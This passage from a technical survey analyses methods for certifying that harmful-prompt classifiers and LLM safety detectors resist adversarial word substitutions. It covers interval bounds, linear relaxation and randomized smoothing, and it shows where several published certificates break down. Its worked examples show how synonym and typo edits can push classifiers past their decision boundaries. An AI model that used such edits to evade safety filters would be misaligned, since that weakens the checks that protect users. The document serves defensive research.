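A large movement doesn't prove that the label changes, either. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, imagines a search system in which a synonym moves a query's embedding by 0.35 while the decision margin is 0.10, and concludes that the ranking of results has changed. These numbers show only that the distance test fails, because whether the decision changes depends on how far the embedding moves towards the boundary.

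### Trying every edit

For very small edits, a defender can run the classifier on every member of the perturbation set instead of computing bounds. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has 20 × 29,999, or about 600,000, single substitutions. Checking them all takes one minute at an assumed 10,000 classifications per second. If none changes the label, the prompt has a certified radius of at least 1 for substitutions. If one does, the defender has found a real attack. Checking the 20 deletions and about 630,000 insertions as well brings the total to about two minutes.

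This method needs no knowledge of the encoder, so it also works for classifiers without a linear head. It is exact if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text. If attackers submit characters, the check must include the tokenizer, since it may split the text of a token sequence into different tokens.

Checking every combination of two substitutions would take more than six months at the same speed, because 190 pairs of positions and 29,999² pairs of replacements give about 1.7 × 10¹¹ texts. Three substitutions give about 3 × 10¹⁶ texts, which would take nearly 100,000 years. More computers could make the two-substitution check practical for a handful of prompts, but not for a test set of thousands.

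The defender also can't add up the drops from single replacements, as they could with a word-count classifier, because in a transformer the effect of one replacement depends on the others. Two replacements might each lower the score by 0.5 but together lower it by 3, for instance if they remove the only two words that reveal the purpose of a request. Testing each replacement on its own therefore proves nothing about pairs unless the defender can separately prove a limit on this interaction.

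Restricting replacements to a short list of synonyms keeps the number of texts to check manageable only when few words can change. With eight alternatives for each of 20 words, 12,160 texts have exactly two substitutions. If every word may change at once, there are 9²⁰ possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

### Safe radii in word-embedding space

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how far a word's embedding can move before the classification changes, rather than listing texts. They held the other words' vectors fixed, but the method also allows several words to move together. The maximal safe radius is the distance from the original text to the nearest point with a different label, and they computed lower and upper bounds on it.

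The lower bound came from carrying linear limits on the activations through the network, layer by layer, using *CNN-Cert* for convolutional networks and a related tool for recurrent ones. A search for actual words that changed the label gave the upper bound. It considered up to 10,000 of the nearest replacements for each word and filtered them by part of speech.

Comparing a safe radius with the embedding table is necessary to find out which word replacements it covers. Every word whose vector lies inside the certified ball is a safe replacement. If the ball contains no other word, the certificate covers no edited text, even though it covers infinitely many vectors. A radius larger than the diameter of the embedding space, the greatest distance between two points in it, covers every possible replacement. La Malfa and colleagues obtained this result for individual words in some film reviews,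 using small embeddings they trained together with the classifier.

Most of their radii were much smaller. On short film-review sentences, the average lower bound for one word was 27.8% of the diameter with 5-dimensional embeddings, 2.3% with 25 dimensions and 0.2% with 100. With GloVe, a standard 50-dimensional embedding, the lower bound on the same data averaged only 0.7% of the diameter, while the upper bound averaged 64.6%. The search found a label-changing replacement for about 37% of the words, so many of these classifications were fragile. For words where it found none, La Malfa and colleagues used the full diameter as the upper bound, which raised its average.

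Distance in these spaces is also a poor guide to meaning. GloVe builds its vectors from the contexts words appear in, and "good" and "bad" share many contexts, so their vectors can be close together. A ball around "good" might therefore include a word that should change the label and leave out a harmless synonym. Adjusting the embeddings to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart raised the lower bounds by up to a factor of two in low dimensions, but helped less in high ones.

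When only one word can change, trying every word in the vocabulary gives a complete answer and is usually the better choice. A safe radius becomes more useful when several words can change, because one calculation covers all the combinations within it. But the region within that radius also contains mixtures of word vectors that no text can produce, and the radius must stop short of any such point that the classifier mislabels. La Malfa and colleagues tested only convolutional and recurrent networks and left networks with attention to future work.

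## Certify word substitutions with interval bounds

In 2019, two groups found ways to certify every combination of synonyms without trying each one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues published theirs in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues published theirs in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Both methods start from a substitution list, which sets the words that may replace each input word. Jia and colleagues let every word change at once, so the median film review in their data had 10³¹ variants.

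Interval bound propagation uses interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper bounds layer by layer through the network. If the lower bound on the final score is above the threshold, no combination of substitutes can change the label. The calculation takes about as much computation as classifying the text twice.

### Two words in two dimensions

Take the prompt "steal passwords", with "grab" as the only substitute for "steal" and "logins" as the only one for "passwords". The list allows four texts. The word vectors are (2, 1) for "steal", (1, 2) for "grab", (3, 0) for "passwords" and (2, 1) for "logins". A small classifier adds the vectors of the two words to get (x₁, x₂) and then computes

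u₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 3,

u₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1,

score = 2·max(u₁, 0) − max(u₂, 0) + 2.

A positive score means "harmful". The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU, and it makes this classifier nonlinear.

The calculation begins with the smallest box that contains each word and its substitutes. For "steal" and "grab", both coordinates run from 1 to 2. For "passwords" and "logins", the first coordinate runs from 2 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. Adding the limits of the two boxes puts x₁ between 3 and 5 and x₂ between 1 and 3.

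Each output of a linear layer is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and the inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. The lower limit of u₂ is therefore 3 − 3 − 1 = −1. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that passes the centre of the box through the layer and multiplies the box's width by the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits.

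| Quantity | Interval bounds | Actual range over the four texts |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 to 5 | always 3 |
| u₂ | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| max(u₁, 0) | 1 to 5 | always 3 |
| max(u₂, 0) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Score | 1 to 12 | 5 to 8 |

The lower bound on the score is 1, so the classifier provably flags all four texts. The lowest actual score is 5. The bound is lower partly because the boxes contain points, such as (1, 1), that are not the vector of any listed word, which reduces the lowest score in the summed box to 3. The bound falls further, to 1, because the calculation combines the lowest u₁, which requires x₁ = 3, with the highest u₂, which requires x₁ = 5. If the operating threshold were 2 points higher, the bound would be −1 and the certificate would fail, even though the classifier would still flag all four texts.

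### A limit on the number of changes

Boxes suit an attacker who may change every word, but they are larger than necessary when the attacker may change at most δ symbols, because they also contain texts with every symbol changed. Huang and colleagues replace them with a simplex, a region spanned by a set of corner points. To get the corners, they take the vector of each text that differs from the original in one symbol and multiply its distance from the original vector by δ, keeping the direction the same. The vector of any text with δ changes is the average of δ of these corners, so it lies inside the simplex.

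They run each corner through the first layer, record the lowest and highest value of each unit, and use ordinary intervals for the later layers. This saves a lot of computation. In their character-level tests on short film-review sentences, a sentence could have up to 206 variants with one typo and over 1.4 million with up to three.

### Training with the bounds

The bounds are nearly useless on a network that wasn't trained with them. An ordinary convolutional network classified 89% of film reviews correctly, but Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of the reviews. They then trained the network to minimise a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and the loss at the worst score that the bounds allow. They increased the boxes from small to full size during training, because starting at full size gave worse results. After this training, the network provably classified 74.2% of reviews correctly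 under every combination of substitutes.

Huang and colleagues used a similar training loss. When only a few changes were allowed, they could also check every permitted text, so their figures in the last column are exact worst-case accuracies. Jia and colleagues' figures are lower bounds from the intervals.

| Task and permitted changes | Ordinary accuracy: normal training / certified training | Accuracy under every permitted change: normal / certified |
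|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, any number of listed words (Jia) | 89% / 81% | 0.1% / 74.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, any number of listed words (Jia) | 83% / 79% | 2.3% / 72.7% |
| Film-review sentences, 3 synonyms (Huang) | 84.8% / 81.7% | 69.8% / 76.5% |
| Film-review sentences, 3 typos (Huang) | 79.8% / 74.2% | 10.3% / 73.1% |
| News topics, 2 typos (Huang) | 89.5% / 87.6% | 65.1% / 87.1% |

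On film reviews, the strongest attack that Jia and colleagues tried left the certified network with 75.0% accuracy. Interval bounds guaranteed at least 74.2%, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

Training on example attacks did not give the same protection. Huang and colleagues trained one network against typos found by HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose replacements. The network kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they checked every combination of up to three typos.

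Certified training works partly by moving the word vectors. Jia and colleagues apply a trainable layer to the vectors before computing the boxes. The layer can rotate the vectors so that a word and its substitutes fit in a narrow box. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews. In the worked example, describing each word by the sum and difference of its coordinates would turn both boxes into line segments and raise the lower bound on the score from 1 to 5, the true minimum.

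Certified training is a poor fit for a linear probe because the probe's encoder stays frozen. Training the head can put more weight on coordinates with narrow intervals, but it can't make any interval narrower. A defender who wants certified training therefore needs a separate encoder, and loses the probe's advantage of needing little extra computation. Certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy. In the film-review experiment, the error rate rose from 11% to 19%. That rate combines false positives and false negatives, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.1% limit on false refusals that Cunningham and colleagues set, but it gives little reason to expect that certified training would meet such a limit.

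### Depth and attention

The slack from combining incompatible extremes, as in the worked example, compounds with depth. Suppose a and b both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next takes half their sum, which is a again. The intervals for a + b and a − b both run from −2 to 2, so the interval for the result does too, which is twice as wide as a's actual range. After ten such pairs of layers, it would be 1,024 times too wide.

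Attention makes this worse. An attention layer multiplies pairs of token vectors to get scores, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average information from the tokens. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for all these operations. For example, the upper bound on a token's weight combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of all the others.

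If two tokens both carry the value 10, their attention-weighted average is always 10. When their scores can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the interval rules put each weight between 0.12 and 0.88 without recording that the two must add up to 1, so the average appears to lie between 2.4 and 17.6. A model with a single attention step can still be certified. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% accuracy, after certified training, for a model that compares two sentences with one such step, but a transformer stacks many of them.

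Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, replaced the constant limits with linear functions of the input. This method, called linear relaxation, keeps track of how quantities depend on one another. In the worked example, u₁ is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing, and max(u₂, 0) never exceeds 0.75·(u₂ + 1) while u₂ lies between −1 and 3. Substituting both into the formula gives

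score ≥ 1.25·x₁ + 2.75·x₂ − 4.

Over the summed box, the right-hand side is at least 2.5, compared with a lower bound of 1 from plain intervals. Each of the two words contributes to it separately, and the contributions are added, as in a word-count classifier. A defender can therefore get the exact answer, 5, without using the box, by picking the worst listed substitute for each word.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to transformers with one to three layers and compared it with plain intervals. They measured how far one word's vector could move before the proof failed. The table shows the average Euclidean distances for ten short Yelp reviews, and the distance to the nearest real word that changed the label.

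| Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear relaxation | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The certified distances shrink with depth, but the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly varies, so the shrinkage probably reflects looser proofs rather than more fragile models. The models were trained in the ordinary way, and certified training might have improved the interval bounds. Like the safe radii of La Malfa and colleagues, the certificate covers a ball around one word's vector rather than a list of substitutions. Shi and colleagues made verification easier by removing the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation layers. They left out BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder, because they considered it too difficult to verify tightly.

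Products cause much of the remaining slack in the bounds. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, the product xy is at least 0 and also at least 2x + 2y − 4. The constant bound is exact when x and y are both 0, and the sloping one is exact when both are 2. Shi and colleagues used the same one for every product. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of the two, which is also a valid bound. They adjust the weights for each product until the proof succeeds or the search ends. They tested TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers, and other models with up to six. With one word altered, the certified distance was up to 3.6 times the older method's at six layers and up to about 2.7 times for TinyBERT.

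These are small sentiment classifiers, whereas guard models can have billions of parameters. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT against substitutions from synonym lists, but by voting over randomly altered copies of the input, which requires only the model's outputs. *NLP Verification* bypasses the encoder by drawing boxes around whole-sentence vectors.

Better bounds for attention may still be possible. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when all the token vectors vary within boxes, but can be done efficiently when each token has a list of substitutes. For vectors that vary continuously, the paper gives an approximate certificate that treats the whole head as one problem instead of bounding each operation separately. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12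 layers, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bounds. None of this yet certifies a whole network. After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of all the words, so its possible values no longer form a short list.

### Who writes the list

So far we have assumed that the substitution list is given. Jia and colleagues built theirs automatically from each word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep antonyms apart. They then used a language model to remove substitutes that made the sentence too improbable. Huang and colleagues took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those with the same part of speech as the original word.

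Such lists contain substitutes that change the meaning. In one review printed by Jia and colleagues, "can't wait till this comes out" became "couldn't wait unless this comes out". The reviewer still likes the film, so the label is still correct. In a harmful prompt, a substitution can change the correct label. "Photograph" is a reasonable substitute for "shoot" in many sentences, but it turns "how to shoot my neighbour from a window" into a far less serious question. If the list allows that replacement, a certificate for the original prompt proves that the classifier flags both versions, and certified training pushes it to do so. Deleting the entry from the list would lose a legitimate substitution in other prompts.

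Small shifts in meaning also add up when substitutions are chained. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, so that swapping them could not change a classifier's output. But they found that following the chains of neighbours put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their certificate therefore only covers replacing each original word with one of its direct neighbours.

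The list can also leave out substitutions that an attacker would use. About 24,400 of the 50,000 words had no substitute, and the certificate treats such words as fixed. Jia and colleagues saw that a classifier could gain certified accuracy without becoming robust if it relied on words outside the list's vocabulary, so they deleted those words from the film reviews before classifying them. Deleting unknown words is unsafe for a harmful-prompt classifier, because one may be the name of a drug or a piece of malware. But if the classifier keeps the word and relies on it, an attacker can switch to a nickname that the list does not contain. The language-model filter also removes replacements that would make a sentence improbable, although an attacker can still use them.

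Allowing any word in the vocabulary as a substitute doesn't solve the problem. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that the change could occur at any position, so every position needs a box around the whole vocabulary, even if the attacker may replace only one word. All prompts of the same length then have the same boxes, so a certificate for one harmful prompt would mean that the classifier flags every prompt of that length. The simplex of Huang and colleagues avoids this, but it has a corner for every possible single substitution, so certifying against one change takes no less computation than trying them all. For two substitutions, the same corners, moved twice as far from the original prompt, cover all the pairs, but the extra distance loosens the bounds.

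## Certify word substitutions by voting over random copies

Unlike interval bounds, randomized smoothing works for a classifier of any size because it uses only the classifier's answers. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, classifies each copy, and flags the prompt if the share of "harmful" votes reaches a threshold. The certificate applies only to this whole voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base classifier that labels each copy.

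When an attacker replaces a word, many random copies of the edited prompt could also have come from the original. The base classifier gives the same answer to the same text, so its votes on those copies can't change. The proof uses the size of this overlap to bound how far the vote share can fall.

### Gaussian noise gives back the linear margin

Cohen and colleagues developed the method for images, where the random change is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If a share p of the copies gets a label and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every shift of Euclidean length less than

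σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function.

For a linear head, this formula gives the distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the score is 15 and the distance to the boundary is 3. Noise with σ = 2 shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 2 · ‖w‖ = 10. A copy loses the label "harmful" only if the noise lowers its score by more than 15, or 1.5 standard deviations, so 93.3% of the copies keep it. The certified radius is 2 × 1.5 = 3. With σ = 1, 99.87% of the copies keep the label and the radius is 1 × 3 = 3. The radius is the same for every σ because σ cancels, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier returns the same classifier with its exact margin.

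Smoothing the head alone therefore adds nothing to the dual-norm formula. To certify robustness to text edits, the defender has to randomise the text before encoding it, which requires discrete noise.

### Sampling from synonym lists

SAFER, Ye and colleagues' method, replaces each word with a random choice from its synonym list, which includes the word itself. Suppose "steal" and "grab" each have ten equally likely candidates and share nine of them. If an attacker replaces "steal" with "grab", 90% of the random choices at that position could have come from either word. After three such replacements, the original and altered prompts have 0.9³ = 72.9% of their random copies in common, so the "harmful" vote share can fall by at most 27.1 percentage points. A prompt that started with 80% "harmful" votes would keep at least 52.9% and still be classified as harmful.

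If the two lists were identical, replacing one word with the other would not change the votes. Giving every word in a group of synonyms the same list would certify any number of replacements within the group, but Jia and colleagues found that such groups can put "good" and "bad" together. Like interval bounds, SAFER gives no guarantee when an attacker uses a word that is not on the lists.

### Random masking

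Masking removes the need for a list of allowed substitutes. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) states that its certificate, unlike SAFER's, lets the attacker put any word at each changed position. The best-known masking method for text classification is RanMASK, which replaces randomly chosen tokens with a mask symbol and has a base classifier vote on the masked copies. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), RanMASK's developers trained the base classifier on masked text, using pretrained models such as BERT.

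Suppose a prompt has n tokens and each copy shows s of them, with every choice of s positions equally likely. An attacker changes d tokens. Now apply the same mask to the original prompt and the attacked one. If the mask hides every changed position, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. Votes can differ only when the mask shows at least one changed token. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s positions out of n, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid all the changed ones, so the share of masks that show a changed token is

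Δ(d) = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

A prompt with a share p of "harmful" votes therefore keeps a share of at least p − Δ(d) after any d substitutions. The certified radius is the largest d for which p − Δ(d) is at or above the threshold. The only assumption about the base classifier is that it always gives the same answer to the same masked text.

The table works this out for a 50-token prompt of which 5 tokens stay visible, with a simple majority as the threshold.

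| Changed tokens | Copies that show at least one | "Harmful" votes needed on the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.192 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 0.276 | 77.6% |
| 4 | 0.353 | 85.3% |
| 5 | 0.423 | 92.3% |
| 6 | 0.487 | 98.7% |
| 7 | 0.546 | more than 100% |

Even unanimous votes can certify at most six substitutions. This limit depends mainly on the share of tokens that stay visible. A 500-token prompt with 50 visible tokens has the same limit, although an attacker has ten times as many positions to choose from. If only 5 of the 500 tokens stay visible, the limit rises to 64, but the base classifier then has to recognise a harmful request from 1% of its tokens.

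Suppose a request in the 50-token example is harmful only because of two words, an action and a target. With 5 tokens visible, both words appear in only 0.8% of the copies. Showing more tokens helps the base classifier but weakens the certificate. A majority vote can certify a substitution only if fewer than half the tokens are visible, and then both words appear in less than a quarter of the copies. A base classifier that needs to see both words therefore can't produce a majority of "harmful" votes, so the defender must either accept one that flags partial evidence or lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% of the votes raises the maximum number of substitutions that can be certified in this example from 6 to 17, but it also means that fewer mistaken votes can cause a false alarm on a benign prompt.

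### From a sample of votes to a guarantee

In these formulas, p is the share over all possible masks. With 5 visible tokens out of 50 there are 2,118,760 masks, and a defender who can classify 10,000 texts per second could check them all in under four minutes, which would make the certificate deterministic. With 10 visible tokens there are about 10 billion masks, so the defender has to estimate p from a random sample.

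Using the observed share directly would be wrong, because a lucky sample can make it too high. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound that fails with at most a chosen probability α. If K of N independent copies get the vote "harmful", the lower bound is the value q for which

P(at least K "harmful" votes out of N, if the true share is q) = α.

If the true share were below q, the probability of a result this good would be below α. At a true share of q, all N votes agree with probability q^N, and setting this equal to α gives q = α^(1/N). With α at 1%, the bound is 0.955 after 100 unanimous votes and 0.9954 after 1,000.

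The same formula gives the number of copies needed. In the 50-token example, certifying three substitutions takes at least 19 copies if all the copies agree, because 0.776 to the power 19 is just below 0.01. Certifying six substitutions takes at least 365 copies.

If the votes are not unanimous, it takes a larger sample to certify the same number of substitutions. With 95 "harmful" votes out of 100, the lower bound on the true "harmful" share is 0.874, which certifies four substitutions. With 950 out of 1,000, it is about 0.932, which certifies five. If the true share is 95%, further copies can't certify six, because six requires 98.7%.

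The error probability α applies to each prompt separately, so among 1,000 certificates issued at 99% confidence, up to ten may be wrong on average. A defender who wants 99% confidence that all 1,000 are right can set α to 0.001% for each prompt, which raises the minimum number of copies needed to certify six substitutions from 365 to 911.

The method also extends to systems that generate text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle to label each answer, for example as harmful or harmless, and relates the number of samples to the certified radius. The theory requires a bound on the oracle's error rate.

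### The certificate as a knapsack problem

The masking proof relies on the fact that a copy either hides every changed token or does not. Other kinds of noise need a more general calculation, and Chen and colleagues use one that works for any random change. They calculate the lowest vote share an attacked prompt could have, given only the share p on the original prompt, by solving a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items under a weight constraint.

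Each possible copy has an original probability, which is the chance that the original prompt produces it, and an attacked probability, which is the chance that the attacked prompt produces it. The base classifier flags copies whose original probabilities add up to p. In the worst case, these are the copies that are common for the original prompt and rare for the attacked one. To find them, we sort all copies by the ratio of attacked to original probability, from lowest to highest, and take them in that order until their original probabilities add up to p. If the last copy would push the sum past p, we take only a fraction of it. The total attacked probability of the selection is a lower bound on the vote share of the attacked prompt.

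Chen and colleagues apply this to two kinds of noise. In the first, a mask symbol replaces each token independently with probability β. A copy that shows a changed token has a ratio of 0, because the attacked prompt can't produce it, and a copy that hides all d changed tokens has a ratio of 1. The second group has a total weight of β^d, so the attacked prompt keeps a vote share of at least

p − (1 − β^d).

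The other kind, uniform noise, replaces each token with probability β by a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary. Suppose β = 0.1, p = 0.95, and the attacker changes one token in a vocabulary of 50,257. Copies that keep the original token come first in the ordering and have a total weight of 0.9. The attacked prompt produces them with probability only 0.000002, because the noise would have to pick the original token by chance. The remaining weight of 0.05 comes from copies with some third token at that position, which both prompts produce equally often. The lower bound is therefore 0.000002 + 0.05 = 0.050002, compared with 0.05 for masking.

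For d changed tokens and a vocabulary of V, let i be the number of changed positions where a copy differs from the original prompt, and j the number where it differs from the attacked one. With a = β/(V − 1), all copies with the same i and j have the ratio (a/(1 − β))^(j − i), and their total weight is

C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i + j − d) · a^i · (1 − β)^(d − i).

The defender can then sort a few groups instead of every possible text. The result depends only on the d changed positions, not on the length of the prompt.

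Chen and colleagues prove that for the same p and β, uniform noise certifies at least as many substitutions as masking when β is at most 1 − 1/V. The difference disappears as the vocabulary grows, and at 50,257 tokens it rarely changes the radius. At β = 0.25 and p = 0.93754, uniform noise certifies two substitutions and masking certifies one, but the two radii are equal at the other five values of p they list for that β. A vote share of exactly 1 under uniform noise would certify any number of substitutions, but it would be a warning sign, because every text of the same length is a possible copy and the base classifier would have to flag all of them.

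The bound is the best possible if p is the only thing known about the base classifier, because some classifier with vote share p attains it. A base classifier that always answers yes or no can't flag a fraction of a copy, and using this fact gives a bound that is at least as good. Computing that second bound exactly can take exponential time, however, and Chen and colleagues used the bound that allows fractions in all their experiments.

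### Certified radii for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues certified four language models instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and to answer "safe" when the harm was unclear. They tested the models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. With β = 0.1, they classified a million noisy copies of each request and used the 99% Clopper–Pearson lower bound in the certificate. The threshold for flagging a prompt was 0.000046, or less than one "unsafe" vote in 20,000.

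| Detector | Mean radius with masking | Mean radius with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Masking sometimes does better here despite the theorem, because the two kinds of noise led to different vote shares.

A diffusion language model, trained to restore corrupted text, repaired the noisy copies before they went to the detector. The proof still holds because the repair model receives only the noisy copy, so when two prompts produce the same copy, the repair and the vote have the same probabilities for both. The repair can still lose votes. In one example, it changed a request for how to "hack into" a corporate network into one for how to "log into" it.

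The threshold and the noise level together set a ceiling on the radius. At β = 0.1, even with unanimous votes, masking leaves the attacked prompt a guaranteed share of only 0.1^d after d substitutions. Four substitutions leave 0.0001 and five leave 0.00001. The share for five is below the threshold, so no prompt can have a radius above four. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times to make longer prompts, the mean radius of Llama-3-8B with masking levelled off at 3.88. At β = 0.25 the ceiling is seven, and the mean reached 6.84. By their annotation, the harmful meaning of these repeated requests would survive 14.60 substitutions.

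The ceiling also helps explain the larger radii in the suffix setting, where they added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise to everything after the first 10 tokens. Llama-3-8B had a mean radius of 6.41 with uniform noise at β = 0.25, and 6.57 with masking, close to the ceiling of seven. The opening of the request was always visible, so nearly every copy got an "unsafe" vote. The radius counts only substitutions in the noisy region, not changes to the first 10 tokens, and it does not guarantee detection if an attacker adds six tokens to a prompt of any length. With β = 1, the noise hides everything after the first 10 tokens, so the detector no longer reads the part that the attacker may change, and the radius becomes infinite.

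Classifying a million copies per request takes a lot of compute. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Chen and colleagues calculated from the stored vote shares that 100,000 copies would have given the same mean radii in six representative configurations, while 10,000 would have lowered the mean from 1.64 to 1.39 for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for uniform noise.

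### The threshold and false alarms

The same six configurations (the two kinds of noise, each with Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o) show how much the certificates depend on the low threshold.

| Threshold | Mean radius with masking | Mean radius with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

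The masking formula explains the zeros. At β = 0.1, a changed token is visible in 90% of the copies. In the worst case, all of those copies vote "safe", leaving at most 10% of the votes for "harmful". Certifying at a threshold of 0.1 would therefore require a unanimous vote over all possible copies, which no finite sample can establish. A majority vote can't certify anything at this noise level, however good the detector is. Hiding 90% of the tokens would restore the ceiling of six under a majority vote, but the detector would again have to recognise a request from a tenth of its words.

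A low threshold is safe only if benign prompts get almost no "unsafe" votes. Even if a detector mislabels only one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless question, its share of "unsafe" votes is 0.0001, more than twice the threshold, so the smoothed classifier flags the question. Chen and colleagues' calibration does not measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, so we don't know whether their detectors would meet the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set.

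The threshold also makes the smoothed classifier slow to run. To be 99% sure that a prompt's vote share is below 0.000046, the defender needs about 100,000 copies with no "unsafe" votes. The defender can flag an obviously harmful prompt after a few copies, but a benign prompt needs the full run, and nearly all traffic is benign. Using fewer copies undermines the guarantee. If an attack lowers a prompt's vote share to just above the threshold, the prompt still counts as flagged under the certificate, but a sample of 1,000 copies would contain no "unsafe" votes about 95% of the time.

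### Fillers, filters and protected tokens

Several methods from 2026 add steps to masking to try to get larger radii. Many of these steps could in principle help, but the proof requires that if a mask hides every token the attacker changed, the copy must be the same as it would have been for the original prompt. A step that uses the hidden tokens or the complete prompt can break this condition.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, add three such steps. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance, and only a fixed number of them remain. After random masking, synonyms of the hidden words fill the gaps. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups the copies by meaning, and only the largest group votes. With GPT-3.5 as the base classifier, 1,000 copies per input and 95% confidence, they report these mean radii:

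| Method | Film-review sentiment | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

All three steps depend on the text that the attacker has edited, and the proof does not account for this dependence. The synonym step causes the most direct failure. Suppose an attacker changes "kill" to "hurt" and the mask hides that word. The synonym step might put "slay" in the original prompt's copy and "injure" in the attacked prompt's copy, but the proof assumes that these copies are identical. Self-denoising avoids this problem because a language model fills the gaps after the masking, so it can work from the visible words alone.

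The ranking step can turn one edit to the original text into many edits to the shortened text. If an attacker replaces a minor word with one that ranks as important, the new word enters the shortened text, pushes another out, and shifts each word between them by one position. The certified radius counts changes to the shortened text, so a radius of three doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same after even one change to the original.

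Clustering can hide a narrow vote. Suppose 51% of the copies form one group, all labelled "harmful", and the other 49% form a second group, all labelled "benign". Only the first group's votes count, so the result looks unanimous. An edit that moves 2% of the copies from the first group to the second makes the second group the largest, and the result flips to "benign". Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius if it raises the winning label's share, but they apply a bound that holds for the unfiltered votes.

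*CluCERT* also multiplies Δ(d) by a factor γ, the chance that a vote changes when a copy shows an edited word, and approximates γ by the vote share. This assumes the edited words matter no more than any others, but an attacker will pick the words that matter most. In the 50-token example with 56% "harmful" votes, the approximation predicts a loss of 0.56 × 0.1, or 5.6 points, which leaves 50.4% and certifies one substitution. But if every copy that shows a particular word gets a "harmful" vote, replacing that word can remove the full 10 points and leave 46%. The radii in *CluCERT* are therefore estimates, and a defender can't rely on them as certificates.

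Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly mask only the semantic tokens, which come from the user. They leave structural tokens, such as the system prompt and chat-format markers, unmasked. This passes the test as long as the application itself inserts the structural tokens and records their positions. If software instead identified them by reading the complete text, an attacker could try to protect their own text from masking by making it look structural.

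They also fine-tune the base model, Llama-3-8B, on prompts with missing tokens so that it recognises harmful requests from fragments. This raises the vote share on which the certificate depends. The proof also allows it, because training ends before any attacker submits a prompt. They mention insertions and deletions in their threat model, but their proof compares texts position by position and covers only substitutions. The usual way to cover insertions and deletions is to delete tokens at random instead of masking them in place.

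The certificate contains an algebraic error. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The proof correctly shows that the winning label's lead over the other label must exceed 2(1 − ρ), since the winning label can lose 1 − ρ of the votes and the other label can gain as many. However, the theorem and the algorithm require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is too small by 1. When 70% of the semantic tokens stay visible, one substitution gives ρ = 0.3, so the lead must exceed 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the certified radius in this setting is zero for every prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a mean radius of 14.6.

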